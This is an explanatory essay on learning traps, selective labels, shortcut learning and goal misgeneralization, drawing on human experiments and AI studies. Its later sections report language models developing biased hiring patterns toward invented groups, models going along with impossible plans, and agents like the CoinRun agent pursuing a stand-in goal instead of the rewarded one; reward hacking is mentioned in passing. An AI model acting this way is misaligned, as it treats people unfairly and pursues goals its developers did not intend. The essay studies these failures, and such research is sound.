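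Fujikawa argues that two errors have opposite effects here. Small samples often miss the rare bad outcome, which makes the risky button look better, while the hot stove effect makes it look worse. Free sampling leaves only the first error. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because Fujikawa did not run a version in which students also saw what the other button would have paid. Barron and Erev had found a figure of 63% with the same buttons in 2003, so the strength of the effect is uncertain.

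Outside the laboratory, Dittmar and Duchin (2016) found that executives who had worked at firms that went bankrupt or suffered other financial shocks later borrowed and invested less. Denrell cites this as support for the hot stove effect. But any lasting influence of bad experience, like the one Malmendier and Nagel found among investors, could also explain the finding, whether or not the executives had stopped taking the risks that would have changed their minds.

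### Traps that need no bad luck

In *The limits of learning*, Rich and Gureckis (2018) use "learning trap" to mean a false belief that persists even after extensive experience. They studied one with a game that Li, Gureckis and Hayes (2021) describe and repeat in *Can losses help attenuate learning traps?* Players meet a series of cartoon bees and decide whether to harvest honey from each one. The bees vary in four features, each with two versions, such as two or six legs and a spotted or striped body, which makes 16 kinds. Players gain 1 point for harvesting from a friendly bee and lose 3 for harvesting from a dangerous one. Only bees with a particular pair of features, for example six legs and stripes, are dangerous.

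Suppose a player loses points to a few six-legged bees and starts avoiding all of them. The player never loses another point, but also never discovers that six-legged bees with spots are friendly. Over one round of the 16 kinds of bee, avoiding all six-legged bees earns 8 points, while the full rule earns 12. Fewer than 25% of players learned the full rule when they saw outcomes only for the bees they approached, but most learned it when they saw the outcome for every bee.

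In *Discussion of "Limits of Learning"*, Bordalo (2025) points out that payoffs in this game are fixed, whereas most experiments of this type use random ones. Bad luck therefore cannot explain the players' mistake. Rich and Gureckis attribute it to selective attention. Once one feature seems to explain the losses, players stop attending to the others. The players' inductive bias towards simple rules creates the mistake, and avoiding the bees then keeps them from correcting it. In *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It* (2015), Rich and Gureckis had used computer models to design ways of helping people out of such traps, but in the later experiments people fell into them even with help that the researchers expected to work.

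Li and colleagues found that one change did help. They reversed the gains and losses, so that most bees lost players 1 point and only those with the special pair of features earned them 3. Among players who saw only the outcomes of their own choices, this made the odds of ending with the full rule rather than a one-feature rule about eight times as high. Their explanation is that losses make people more attentive, but the design suggests a simpler one. In the reversed game, a player who approaches every six-legged bee loses a point on half of them and so keeps getting evidence that the rule is incomplete, whereas in the original game a player with the incomplete rule sees only gains.

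In *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults*, Liquin and Gopnik found that children explored more and learned more than adults in an approach-or-avoid task containing a learning trap.

### Equal groups that come to seem unequal

Learners who stop looking once they are comfortable may form false beliefs about people as well as about bees. In *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result From Locally Adaptive Exploration*, Bai, Fiske and Griffiths (2022) invented a city with four groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. In each of 40 rounds, a player picks someone from one group to help with a business and earns a point if that person helps. Players do not know that members of every group help 90% of the time.

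The researchers first simulated a player that uses Thompson sampling, a standard method for balancing looking for better options against using good ones already found. It keeps a range of plausible success rates for each group, draws one rate at random from each range, and picks the group with the highest draw. It estimates each group's success rate with the cautious formula from the previous section, (k + 1)/(n + 2) after k successes in n meetings. An untried group stays at 50%, while a group rises to 67% after helping once and 75% after helping twice, so the player becomes more likely to pick it again. The simulated player ends up with a fairly accurate estimate for one group, which it found by chance, and estimates that are too low for the rest.

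People behaved similarly. In the larger of two experiments, with 2,005 participants, those who chose for themselves met their favourite group 20 times on average and their least favourite six times. The table shows participants' estimates of how many times out of 100 each group would help, with the groups ranked separately for each participant. The correct answer for every group is 90.

| How participants met people | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
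|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose for themselves | 84 | 72 | 62 | 52 |
| Watched another participant's choices and results | 89 | 75 | 65 | 54 |
| Watched the same choices with results in a new order | 91 | 79 | 70 | 59 |
| Met ten people from each group | 90 | 84 | 77 | 68 |

Even the last row shows some spread, because ten meetings are a small sample and ranking the groups exaggerates chance differences. The gap between the first and last rows is therefore a better measure of the effect. Participants who only watched were at least as biased as those who chose, which suggests that the skewed sample matters more than the feeling of being in control.

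In the first experiment, participants who chose whom to meet also rated the groups as more different in warmth and competence than participants who met people at random did. These ratings suggest that a guess of 52 for a group the participant has hardly met may express a stereotype, and not just ignorance from someone who was asked for a number.

The hot stove effect requires a bad experience, but here a good experience with one group is enough to end the search. The player loses nothing by stopping, because any way of choosing earns about 36 points out of 40. If the jobs were real, the people the player never picked would lose out.

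### Language models as hiring consultants

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave language models a version of this game in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*. The model fills 40 vacancies on a mayor's behalf. For each one, it chooses among four applicants, one from each group, and then learns whether the hire succeeded. The jobs are of four types, represented by doctors, lawyers, childcare aides and janitors. Every applicant has a 90% chance of success in every job.

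The researchers measured how far each group became confined to particular types of job. If p₁ to p₄ are the shares of a group's hires that went to each type, the group's score is

2 + Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

which is 0 if the hires are spread evenly and 2 if they all have the same type of job. Random hiring averages 0.25, because 40 vacancies never divide perfectly. Human players, whose results come from *Costly Exploration Produces Stereotypes With Dimensions of Warmth and Competence*, averaged 0.84. The leading models in the test averaged 1.39, and OpenAI's o3 reached 1.83. Newer and larger models scored higher than their predecessors, even though they did better on a standard test of social bias that asks separate questions. Tech Brew's *AI has a big workplace bias problem*, a July 2026 report on the research, lists GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash as the newest models in the test.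 Developers have since released stronger ones.

The models could not have copied prejudices about the Tufa or the Weki from human writing, because the groups do not exist. A model might still associate an invented name with a type of job, but then it should make the same assignments in every game. For most models, assignments varied between games about as much as they did between human players. Claude Sonnet 4 was an exception. When it answered without writing out its reasoning, its assignments were much more consistent from game to game, so fixed associations may explain part of its high score.

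Changing the success rate gives further evidence about the cause. When Wu and colleagues cut it to 10%, GPT-4o's hiring became close to random. This resembles the reversed bee game, where frequent losses also kept learners looking. With more realistic success rates, from 6% to 87% depending on the job, GPT-4o's score rose again to 0.82, or 0.60 when it wrote out its reasoning.

Making the models' outputs more random had little effect, and asking them to be fair helped only sometimes. The most effective change was a bonus of 1/(1 + m) points for each hire, where m is the number of people from the same group the model had already hired for that type of job. With the bonus, nearly every model except Gemini spread the groups more evenly than random hiring would. The models had been following their original instructions, which gave them no reason to try anyone new.

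### Outcomes that past decisions concealed

Many programs make no choices during training but learn from records produced by other people's choices. A bank, for instance, can find out whether someone repays a loan only by lending to them. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this the selective labels problem, because the outcomes used as training labels exist only for the people selected. Judges' bail decisions raise the same problem.

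Suppose 200 applicants have the same short credit history. A loan officer interviews them and lends to the 100 who seem most reliable, and 5 of these default. Of the 100 she turns down, 25 would have defaulted. A program that learns from the bank's records, which don't include the officer's impressions, will estimate a 5% risk for every applicant with this credit history. If the bank then replaces the officer with the program and lends to all 200, it will expect 10 defaults and get 30. Testing the program on loans left out of its training data would not have revealed the problem, because those loans also went only to people who had impressed the officer.

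The records can also mislead in the opposite direction. If the bank has always refused to lend to a certain group, it has no record of repayments from them that could show it was wrong.

People who judge character face the same gap, and *Confidence in Judgment* (Einhorn and Hogarth, 1978) explains how it can make them overconfident. If 80% of applicants for a job would do it well, a manager who hires at random will see 80% of recruits succeed and may take this as proof of good judgment. The manager could discover the mistake only by learning that the rejected applicants would have done just as well. Some hiring programs also learn from people who have already been hired. A researcher interviewed by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) describes models that learn from each firm's current employees in a role, who probably aren't very diverse to begin with.

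Treatment can make a dangerous condition look safe in medical data. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a 1990s project that trained programs to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. One program learned the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. Asthma patients in the data had done better than average because doctors knew that asthma made pneumonia more dangerous and usually sent them straight to intensive care. If a hospital had used the rule to decide whom to send home, asthma patients would have lost the care that had lowered their risk.

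A neural network was the most accurate program in that project, but the team chose a simpler model for use with patients because they could read its rules. The network might have learned other patterns of the same kind without anyone noticing.

Predictive policing adds the feedback loop described earlier, in which a program's predictions affect the data it later receives. In *To Predict and Serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) applied a published prediction method to police records of drug crime in Oakland, California. Survey-based estimates suggested that drug users lived all over the city, but the recorded crimes came mainly from a few poor and largely non-white neighbourhoods. The method would have sent officers back to those neighbourhoods.

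Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2018), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, analysed this process with a mathematical model. In a simple case, two districts have identical crime rates and one recorded crime each. Every day, the police send a patrol to one district, with a probability equal to that district's share of recorded crime, and add any crime the patrol finds to the records. The shares eventually settle at levels determined by early luck, and every split between the districts is equally likely. There is an even chance that one of the districts will end up with more than three-quarters of the patrols.

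Extra visits correct a diner's overly high opinion of a restaurant because the diner judges the average meal. The policing program instead counts crimes without adjusting for the number of patrols, so extra patrols push the count up. Ensign and colleagues show that giving less weight to crimes found in heavily patrolled districts can remove the runaway effect, though every district must still receive some patrols.

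### Kind and wicked environments

In *Educating Intuition*, the psychologist Robin Hogarth (2001) distinguished kind learning environments, where feedback is a good guide to the situations where people will use what they learn, from wicked ones, where feedback is missing or misleading. Weather forecasting is fairly kind because the forecaster soon sees whether it rained, and the forecast does not affect the rain.

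Hogarth's best-known example, drawn from the essayist Lewis Thomas, is an early twentieth-century New York physician who was admired for recognising typhoid before patients had clear symptoms. His predictions kept coming true because he was spreading the disease himself, by examining patients' tongues with his fingers without washing his hands in between.

More experience could only have made this physician more confident, and checking his predictions against later cases would have seemed to confirm his skill. His mistake is the reverse of the one behind the asthma rule. In the pneumonia data, doctors prevented the deaths that would have shown the danger, whereas this physician caused the illnesses that seemed to prove him right. No one could have detected either problem from predictions and outcomes alone, without a record of what the doctors did in between.

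Whether an environment is kind also depends on what the learner sees. The original bee game was wicked for players who saw only the results of their own choices, but much kinder for those who saw every result.

### What it costs to find out

The easiest remedy is to find out how the options the learner passed over turned out. This worked in the bee game and in Fetchenhauer and Dunning's study of trust. An investor can look up how the shares they did not buy have performed, and a bank can sometimes learn whether applicants it refused repaid loans from other lenders. But such outcomes exist only when somebody else took the chance, and applicants whom another bank accepted are probably safer than those whom every bank refused. Nobody can observe how a pneumonia patient in intensive care would have fared at home.

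A learner can find out about options it usually rejects by exploring, which means sometimes choosing an option that looks worse. Suppose a bank lends to 500 people picked at random from those it would normally refuse, and 20% of them default. It now knows the default rate for such applicants to within about 3.5 percentage points. The choice has to be random, because if a loan officer picks the most promising 500, they won't represent the whole group. The bank loses money on 100 bad loans, and 100 borrowers now have a default on their records, but the other 400 received loans that they could repay and would otherwise have been refused.

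Rewarding variety, as in the hiring game, is simpler because the learner does not need a separate experiment. The diversity bonus did not reduce the number of successful hires there because the groups had equal success rates. Wu and colleagues note that it can do so if success rates differ between groups, for example because of education.

Sometimes circumstances force people to explore. Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2017) studied a strike that closed part of the London Underground and made many commuters try new routes. Some kept their new route after the strike ended, which suggests they had been using a worse one for years. The strike inconvenienced everyone, including commuters whose usual route was already the best.

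A randomized trial is the most reliable way to separate the effect of a treatment from the reasons for giving it. If doctors assign patients to intensive care at random, those with asthma will no longer get better care than others, and their higher risk will show up in the results. But trials are slow and expensive, and may need thousands of patients to detect a rare harm. This one would also be indefensible, because doctors already had good reason to think that asthma patients needed intensive care, and some of those sent home would die.

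A player who explores in the bee game risks only their own points. When a hospital, bank or police force explores, most of the risk falls on other people, while much of the benefit goes to the institution and to those it deals with later. Medical ethics therefore generally requires that patients consent to a trial and that experts be uncertain which treatment is better. A program that varies its decisions to improve its data, without telling the people affected, may meet neither condition. But refusing to explore also harms people, such as applicants whom a bank wrongly turns down year after year. They are harder to identify because no record shows that they would have repaid.

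Institutions can limit the harm by exploring where mistakes are small and reversible, such as by making a small first loan. They can also draw on knowledge from outside the data. Caruana and colleagues built a model that let doctors see the asthma rule and correct it by hand, and its accuracy was competitive with that of less readable methods. Such a correction requires someone who already knows why the pattern is misleading, and there may be no such person if the institution has never accepted a certain group or never withheld a certain treatment.

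## Training cases that fit more than one rule

The pneumonia records in the previous section fitted two explanations equally well. Either asthma protected patients or doctors gave asthma patients better care. Philosophers call it underdetermination when the evidence is consistent with more than one conclusion.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, give a simple example in which a network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars appear only at the top right or bottom left, and moons only at the top left or bottom right. The network could therefore learn to sort the pictures by shape or by position:

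| Picture | Answer by shape | Answer by position |
|---|---|---|
| Training: star, top right | Star | Star |
| Training: star, bottom left | Star | Star |
| Training: moon, top left | Moon | Moon |
| Training: moon, bottom right | Moon | Moon |
| Later: star, top left | Star | Moon |
| Later: moon, top right | Moon | Star |

More training pictures of the same kind would not help, because the two rules would agree on all of them. Most people would sort by shape, but the network sorted by position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers stopped linking position to shape. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which detects the same small patterns everywhere in a picture, could not have learned to sort by position. The network's design, not the pictures, determined which rule it learned.

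### Grue emeralds and the no-free-lunch theorem

The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that this problem affects even a generalization as simple as "all emeralds are green." He called an object "grue" if it is green and someone observes it before a chosen future date, or if it is blue and nobody observes it before then. Every emerald anyone has seen so far is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the evidence equally well, but they predict different colors for emeralds that people will first see after that date.

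Whether a colour word needs a date in its definition depends on which words the learner starts with. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen", which has the same definition with the colours swapped, would have to define "green" as grue if observed before the date and bleen otherwise. The date is therefore not a good reason to reject "grue". The emeralds support both "green" and "grue", so the preference for "green" comes from the learner.

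The no-free-lunch theorems are a related result in machine learning. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate them with someone who guesses each morning whether the day's oatmeal will be tasty, based on the days before. Over three days there are eight possible histories and eight possible patterns of right and wrong guesses. For any fixed method of guessing, each history produces a different pattern, so every method gets all three days right in one history, two days right in three histories, one day right in three histories, and no days right in one. If all eight histories are equally likely, every method is right half the time on average, even one that predicts a tasty bowl after every bad one.

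Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that any procedure that turns data into conclusions must have an inductive bias. They reject the stronger conclusion, drawn by some researchers, that all learning methods are equally good. That conclusion relies on treating every history as equally likely, which they say amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. Under that assumption, the chance of an eleventh tasty bowl after ten in a row would still be 50%. Many standard methods take their inductive bias as a separate input, like the set of functions Ω in the loan example. Theory can then show that a method makes good use of Ω, but not that Ω was a good choice.

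Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that a broad bias towards simple patterns suits most real problems. They measure the complexity of data by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Among all strings of zeros and ones of a given length, at most one in 512 can be shortened by ten digits or more, so nearly all possible data sets have no pattern to learn. Real data sets are usually far simpler, and neural networks have the bias that suits them. Even networks designed for photographs did well on tables of airline delays rearranged as images.

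This explains why learning works so often, but a preference for simple rules can also cause errors. "Contains snow" may be a simpler rule than "contains a snowmobile", in which case a learner that favours simplicity will choose the wrong one.

### What makes a bias bad

Antony (2022), in *The Importance of Being Partial*, argues that people could know very little without biases. Children master a language by about age four, although the speech they hear fits many grammars, so they must favour some grammars from the start. Johnson (2024), in *Varieties of Bias*, defines a bias as whatever leads a learner to one conclusion when the evidence fits several. For example, a shaded circle could be a bump lit from above, a dent lit from below or a flat drawing. People see a bump because human vision works as if light comes from above, which is usually true. The assumption misleads them when the circle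 is a flat drawing, and it would mislead a deep-sea animal if most of its light came from below.

According to Antony, good and bad biases can come from the same mental habits, used in different environments. People tend to assume that members of a category share a hidden nature, so they accept that "ticks carry Lyme disease" although only a tiny fraction of ticks do. This habit is a useful precaution with ticks, but it produces prejudice when people apply it to a religious or ethnic group after a few members have committed violence.

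However, a bias can fit its environment because the environment is unjust. Suppose a program predicts that women will do worse in a mathematics degree, and the prediction is accurate because universities treat women unfairly. Antony would say that injustice has deformed this environment, but that judgement depends on a moral standard as well as on whether the predictions come true.

The philosopher Thomas Kelly, whose view Johnson compares with the functional one, includes such a standard in his definition of bias as a systematic departure from a genuine norm. In a reply to Johnson, *In Defense of Bias*, Kelly argues that many typical biases are not best understood as responses to underdetermination. For instance, an evaluator who ignores a woman's excellent grades is not choosing between conclusions that fit the evidence equally well. Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, objects to recognising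 a neutral sense of "bias" at all. These disputes are partly about the word "bias". A learner needs some preference among rules, whatever it is called, and judging that preference requires knowing where the learner will use it and what counts as an error there.

### Clever Hans and the student who memorises

Geirhos and colleagues call the use of rules like the snow rule "shortcut learning", and they note that animals and students take shortcuts too. The best-known animal example is Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to understand spoken questions. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that closer study showed the horse relied on subtle changes in the questioner's expression and could not answer without seeing a face. Geirhos and colleagues add a story they heard from another researcher, about rats that seemed to distinguish colours in a maze but were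 smelling the paint. In both cases, the animals could succeed in a way the experimenters had not considered.

Their human example is the student mentioned earlier who learns superficially for a test. They cite education research finding that rote learning helped students on multiple-choice exams, while essay questions discouraged it. But such a student may know that they do not understand the subject and may want only the grade, whereas the horse had no way of knowing what its questioners were trying to test.

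A 1942 experiment by the psychologist Abraham Luchins avoids this problem, because people gained nothing by taking the shortcut. Luchins asked them to measure out water using three jars. With jars of 21, 127 and 3 units and a target of 100, they could fill the largest jar, then pour off the first jar once and the smallest twice (127 − 21 − 3 − 3). After several problems with the same solution, they got jars of 23, 49 and 3 and a target of 20. Most people still used the practised method, which works, although 23 − 3 is much easier. Many then failed with jars of 28, 76 and 3 and a target of 25, where the practised method gives 42 and the answer is 28 − 3. People who had not done the practice problems rarely had this trouble.

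The rule that misled people here was the more complicated one, so what a learner finds easy also depends on what it already knows. Similarly, animals that have learned that a flash of light predicts food sometimes fail to learn that a second signal predicts it just as well.

### A pneumonia detector that recognised hospitals

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. They trained a network on X-rays from two of them, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and tested it on new X-rays. They scored the network by the probability that it would rate a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia as more suspicious than a randomly chosen one without, so guessing would score 0.5.

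| Test X-rays | Score |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana, which supplied no training X-rays | 0.815 |

The network did better on the two hospitals combined than on either one alone because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH's. Mount Sinai supplied about 91% of all the pneumonia cases in the two collections but only 20% of the other X-rays. Rating every Mount Sinai X-ray as more suspicious than every NIH one, without looking at the lungs, therefore scores 0.861. The network could have used this rule, since another network that the researchers trained to identify the hospital was right more than 99.9% of the time for both hospitals.

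Zech and colleagues then changed how common pneumonia was in each hospital's sample by selecting which patients to include. When the rates were equal, the network performed about as well in Indiana as on new X-rays from the training hospitals. When one hospital's rate was roughly ten times the other's, the network improved at the training hospitals but not in Indiana. Only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia, so the scores there are imprecise, but the experiment is stronger evidence for the hospital explanation than the original drop in performance.

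Using the hospital as evidence is sometimes reasonable. As in the taxi puzzle, the underlying rates matter, and a doctor at Mount Sinai had good reason to suspect pneumonia more often than one at the NIH. The shortcut becomes dangerous if doctors think the score reflects only what is visible in the lungs, or if they use the program at a hospital where the clues it learned no longer predict pneumonia. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* reports that models for detecting COVID-19 lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from new hospitals.

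Newer X-ray models have related problems. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to add one disease at a time to X-rays that had shown none. Every model they tested also changed its ratings for the other diseases. Some of these changes may be reasonable, because the edits often also enlarged the heart. Training a model on both real and edited X-rays largely corrected the problem and improved accuracy for most diseases at other hospitals. However, the retrained model tended to underrate a disease when another was present, probably because each edit had added only one.

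### Language models and the car wash

Text contains shortcuts too. Geirhos and colleagues describe a test of reasoning on which BERT, an early language model, could beat chance by looking for words such as "not". When researchers removed these clues, its performance dropped to chance.

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar weakness in much more capable models. When asked whether someone who wants to wash their car should drive or walk to a car wash 50 metres away, some models recommended walking because the distance is so short, though this would leave the car at home. The researchers wrote 1,145 questions about impossible plans, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or paying with photographs of banknotes, and included numbers that encourage models to calculate.

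To pass, a model had to point out the problem and not go along with the plan. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest pass rate, at 54.8% of the questions, followed by GPT-5.5 at 45.5%. Eight of the 12 models passed on fewer than 30%, and adding more numbers made failure more likely. The models often had the relevant knowledge, since they could state it when asked without the distracting task. Some mentioned the problem but went along with the plan anyway. Adding a short instruction prevented many of the failures.

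The researchers kept questions that had made a strong model fail, so these figures are not estimates of how often models fail in everyday use. Developers have also released stronger models since. The test does not show what causes the weakness. One plausible explanation is that most problems in training text can be solved and contain only relevant numbers. The rules "calculate with the numbers" and "check that the plan makes sense, then calculate" would then give the same answer in nearly every training case. To test this explanation, researchers would have to train models on text with more impossible problems.

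### When the reward is right but the goal is wrong

Underdetermination can also affect what a system pursues. In goal misgeneralization, the reward is correct, but during training it always coincides with something else. The system learns to pursue that other thing, and continues to pursue it competently in situations where it no longer coincides with the reward.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated this with CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. The levels varied in many ways, but during training the coin was always at the right-hand end, and the agent learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles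 but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in this way collected the coin in 59.13% of the test levels. A program that only moved right, with random jumps, collected it in 55.50%, because the coin was often in its path. The agent's score is therefore weak evidence that it was ever looking for coins.

Langosco and colleagues also examined the two parts of their agent, one that chooses actions and one that estimates future reward. The estimates were highest near the wall at the end of the level, and the presence of a coin there made no clear difference. When the researchers made the wall passable, the character went through it and kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall. "Get the coin", "reach the wall" and "move right" had all fitted the training levels. Instead of "get the coin", the part that estimates reward had learned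 "reach the wall" and the part that chooses actions had learned "move right".

Unlike a reward-hacking system, which scores well on a faulty reward, the CoinRun agent scored badly on a correct one, so the remedy was to change the training levels. Placing the coin at random in only 2% of them greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. The problem was harder to fix in a maze game, where an agent trained to find cheese in the top right corner kept heading there until the cheese had appeared across quite a large area during training.

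The CoinRun agent may have no goal, only a habit of moving right. Geirhos and colleagues adapt a rule that the psychologist Lloyd Morgan proposed for animals, and advise against crediting a machine with a high-level ability if a shortcut explains its behaviour. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, the agent's behaviour is harder to explain as a habit of moving in one direction. This agent earned reward only for opening chests, and opening each chest used up one key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

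Luchins's water-jar experiment is a partial human counterpart, but he told people how much water to measure, so they could only be wrong about the method. A closer test would give people a game with a running score but no instructions, keep the rewarded object in one place at first, and then move it. The object would have to be unfamiliar, because people who have played video games already expect coins to be worth collecting.

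### Choosing cases on which the rules disagree

The CoinRun results suggest that a few well-chosen cases can be more useful than many similar ones. In *Intercepting the Kangaroo*, Cordella and Cappelli (2026) tested this idea with a program that had to work out the meanings of six invented words from descriptions of simple scenes. If a word meant "red and fast", for example, every scene so far might also fit "red and triangular". The program accepted at least one wrong meaning in 12 of 50 runs when it checked its guesses against random scenes, but in none of 50 runs when it chose scenes that could distinguish between the remaining meanings.

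The program chose from a complete list of 32 possible meanings, and its informant never made mistakes. Engineers have no such list for X-rays or for the goals an agent might learn. They can vary a coin's position once they suspect that position matters, but they may not think of the right thing to vary.

### The evolutionary analogy

Langosco and colleagues compare goal misgeneralization with human evolution. Natural selection favours traits that lead to more descendants, yet people tend to care more about things such as food and love than about having many descendants. For example, when sugar was scarce, a taste for sweet foods such as fruit and honey helped people survive and raise children, because these foods were valuable sources of energy. Sugar is now cheap and abundant, and the same taste contributes to obesity and tooth decay.

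The analogy is informative because selection for one outcome produced highly capable creatures that pursue others. Like the CoinRun agent, people kept their abilities when conditions changed, and they use them to refine sugar and invent sweeteners that provide almost no energy. This may happen because a meal's taste is immediate, whereas its effect on someone's number of descendants takes decades to appear. Langosco and colleagues expect AI systems to learn stand-ins that are simpler than the intended goal or provide more frequent feedback, and they think complex environments contain many of them. They also cite work by Singh and colleagues in which learners with limited experience or computing power often earned more of the true reward when trained on a stand-in. A taste for sweetness may therefore have served early humans better than trying to maximise descendants directly.

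The main objection is that evolution and training are too different to compare. Selection changes genes over many generations, and genes influence behaviour only by shaping a brain that then learns for itself. Training adjusts a network's weights directly in response to its outputs. Developers can also choose the training cases, test a system before releasing it, and train it again when conditions change. Selection, by contrast, has had little time to respond to cheap sugar. Early humans also had no concept of genetic fitness that selection could have made them pursue, while a language model has learned a great deal from its training text about what people want.

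These differences do not remove the risk. Developers can add only the cases they think of, and the loophole experiments by Choi and colleagues showed that knowing what people want is not enough.

It is also unclear which failure the analogy illustrates. If evolution is the training process and having descendants is the reward, a harmful taste for sugar is goal misgeneralization. But people also learn what to eat during their own lives, and sweetness is part of the reward. On this reading, someone who eats mostly sweets is doing well on a badly specified reward, which is closer to reward hacking. The first reading suggests that developers should vary the training conditions, and the second that they should improve the reward.

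Sweetness is also an example that people picked because it went wrong. Evolution produced parents' care for their children too, and that care still generally helps parents leave descendants. The analogy therefore shows that selecting for an outcome can produce capable creatures that pursue something else, but it doesn't show how often training will do the same. Experiments that vary the training conditions are better evidence on that question, although CoinRun is far simpler than the work people now give AI agents.

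## How biases pass from people to language models and back

The CoinRun agent learned to run to the right without ever seeing a person play. Language models learn mostly from human writing, so they can also pick up people's errors. People who use the models may then pick up errors from them, including some that originated in the models.

### What word patterns record about people

A program can learn a stereotype from text that never states one. If writers use "she" near "nurse" more often than near "engineer", a program that tracks which words occur together will learn that difference. Princeton CITP's *Language necessarily contains human biases*, a blog post by one of the researchers who measured such associations, describes how word embeddings store these patterns by representing each word as a point in a 300-dimensional space, with words of similar meaning close together.

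Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, adapted the Implicit Association Test from psychology to embeddings. In the original test, people sort words into categories as fast as they can by pressing one of two keys. Some people identify "tulip" as a flower more quickly when flowers share a key with pleasant words than when flowers share a key with unpleasant words. Psychologists take this as a sign that those people associate flowers with pleasant things.

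An embedding has no reaction times, so Caliskan and colleagues used the angle between two words' vectors, which are the arrows from the centre of the space to each word. The cosine of this angle is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For each word w, the test calculates

s(w) = average cosine with pleasant words − average cosine with unpleasant words

If "tulip" averages 0.30 with the pleasant words and 0.10 with the unpleasant ones, its s is 0.20. If "wasp" averages 0.08 and 0.22, its s is −0.14. The test then subtracts the insects' average s from the flowers' average s and divides the difference by the standard deviation of s across both groups.

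Caliskan and colleagues used embeddings built from 840 billion words of text to reproduce a range of results that psychologists had obtained from people, including a harmless preference for flowers over insects and racial and gender stereotypes. *Attesting Biases and Discrimination using Language Semantics* (2019) recounts that they also measured how close women's names were to occupation names and compared the results with official US employment statistics. Accurate facts about who works as a nurse, harmless preferences and prejudices all enter an embedding through patterns of word use, and the method does not separate them.

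Embeddings match average results from groups of people, so they cannot be used to tell what any one writer believes. Psychologists also disagree about what the original test measures. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) describe growing support for the view that the test reflects patterns in people's surroundings more than their private attitudes. For example, people rate the word "cause" as neutral, but indirect tests show that they associate it with bad things, probably because it often appears near words like "damage" and "illness".

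Presumably nobody is prejudiced against the word "cause". People and programs both seem to have learned this association from the words that usually appear near the word, so the association probably has the same source in both. A racial stereotype gets into text through writers' attitudes and the inequality of their society, and the program copies it from there. Both explanations can apply to the same stereotype, because people may also have learned it partly from what they read.

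*Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) offers a way to test for copying by estimating how an embedding's bias would change if particular documents were missing from its training data. This test would not catch every human influence, because people's biases also affect how they develop, test and interpret a model, as psychologists point out in *The Sins of the Parents Are to Be Laid Upon the Children*.

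### Pretraining, instruction data and chance

Cognitive biases are harder to trace than word associations, because they appear in how a model answers a question rather than in which words lie close together. In the framing effect, for instance, people find a treatment more attractive when told that 90% of patients survive than when told that 10% die. Most researchers cannot afford to pretrain a large model repeatedly on different text to see which passages produce such an effect.

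Itzhak and colleagues traced such biases mainly to pretraining by swapping instruction data between models, which takes less computation because only the post-training varies. They used two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and two sets of instruction data. Tulu-2 consists of conversations between users and assistants, while Flan covers more than 1,000 separate language tasks. They trained every combination three times with different random seeds, which determine the order of the training examples and the starting values of some weights. A bias that comes from the instruction data should appear in either model when it is trained on that data, while a bias that comes from pretraining should stay with the model whichever data is used. Any differences between seeds are due to chance.

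The random seed used in training somewhat affected the results. A model trained on identical data could score near zero on a bias with one seed and much higher with another. Bias scores varied slightly more between seeds than knowledge test scores did. Researchers who train each model only once can therefore mistake a chance result for an effect of the data.

To compare the other two sources, the researchers treated each model's 32 bias scores as a point in space and measured the distances between models. If a grouping reflects real differences in bias, models in the same group should be closer together than models in different groups.

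| Models grouped by | Average distance within groups | Average distance between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 1.18 | 1.33 |
| Instruction data | 1.24 | 1.28 |
| Random labels | 1.25 | 1.27 |

Grouping the models by pretraining worked best, but the groups still overlapped a good deal. The pattern was clearest for two biases on which the original models erred in opposite directions. One was belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. After the instruction data was swapped, most versions of OLMo still leaned one way and most versions of T5 the other.

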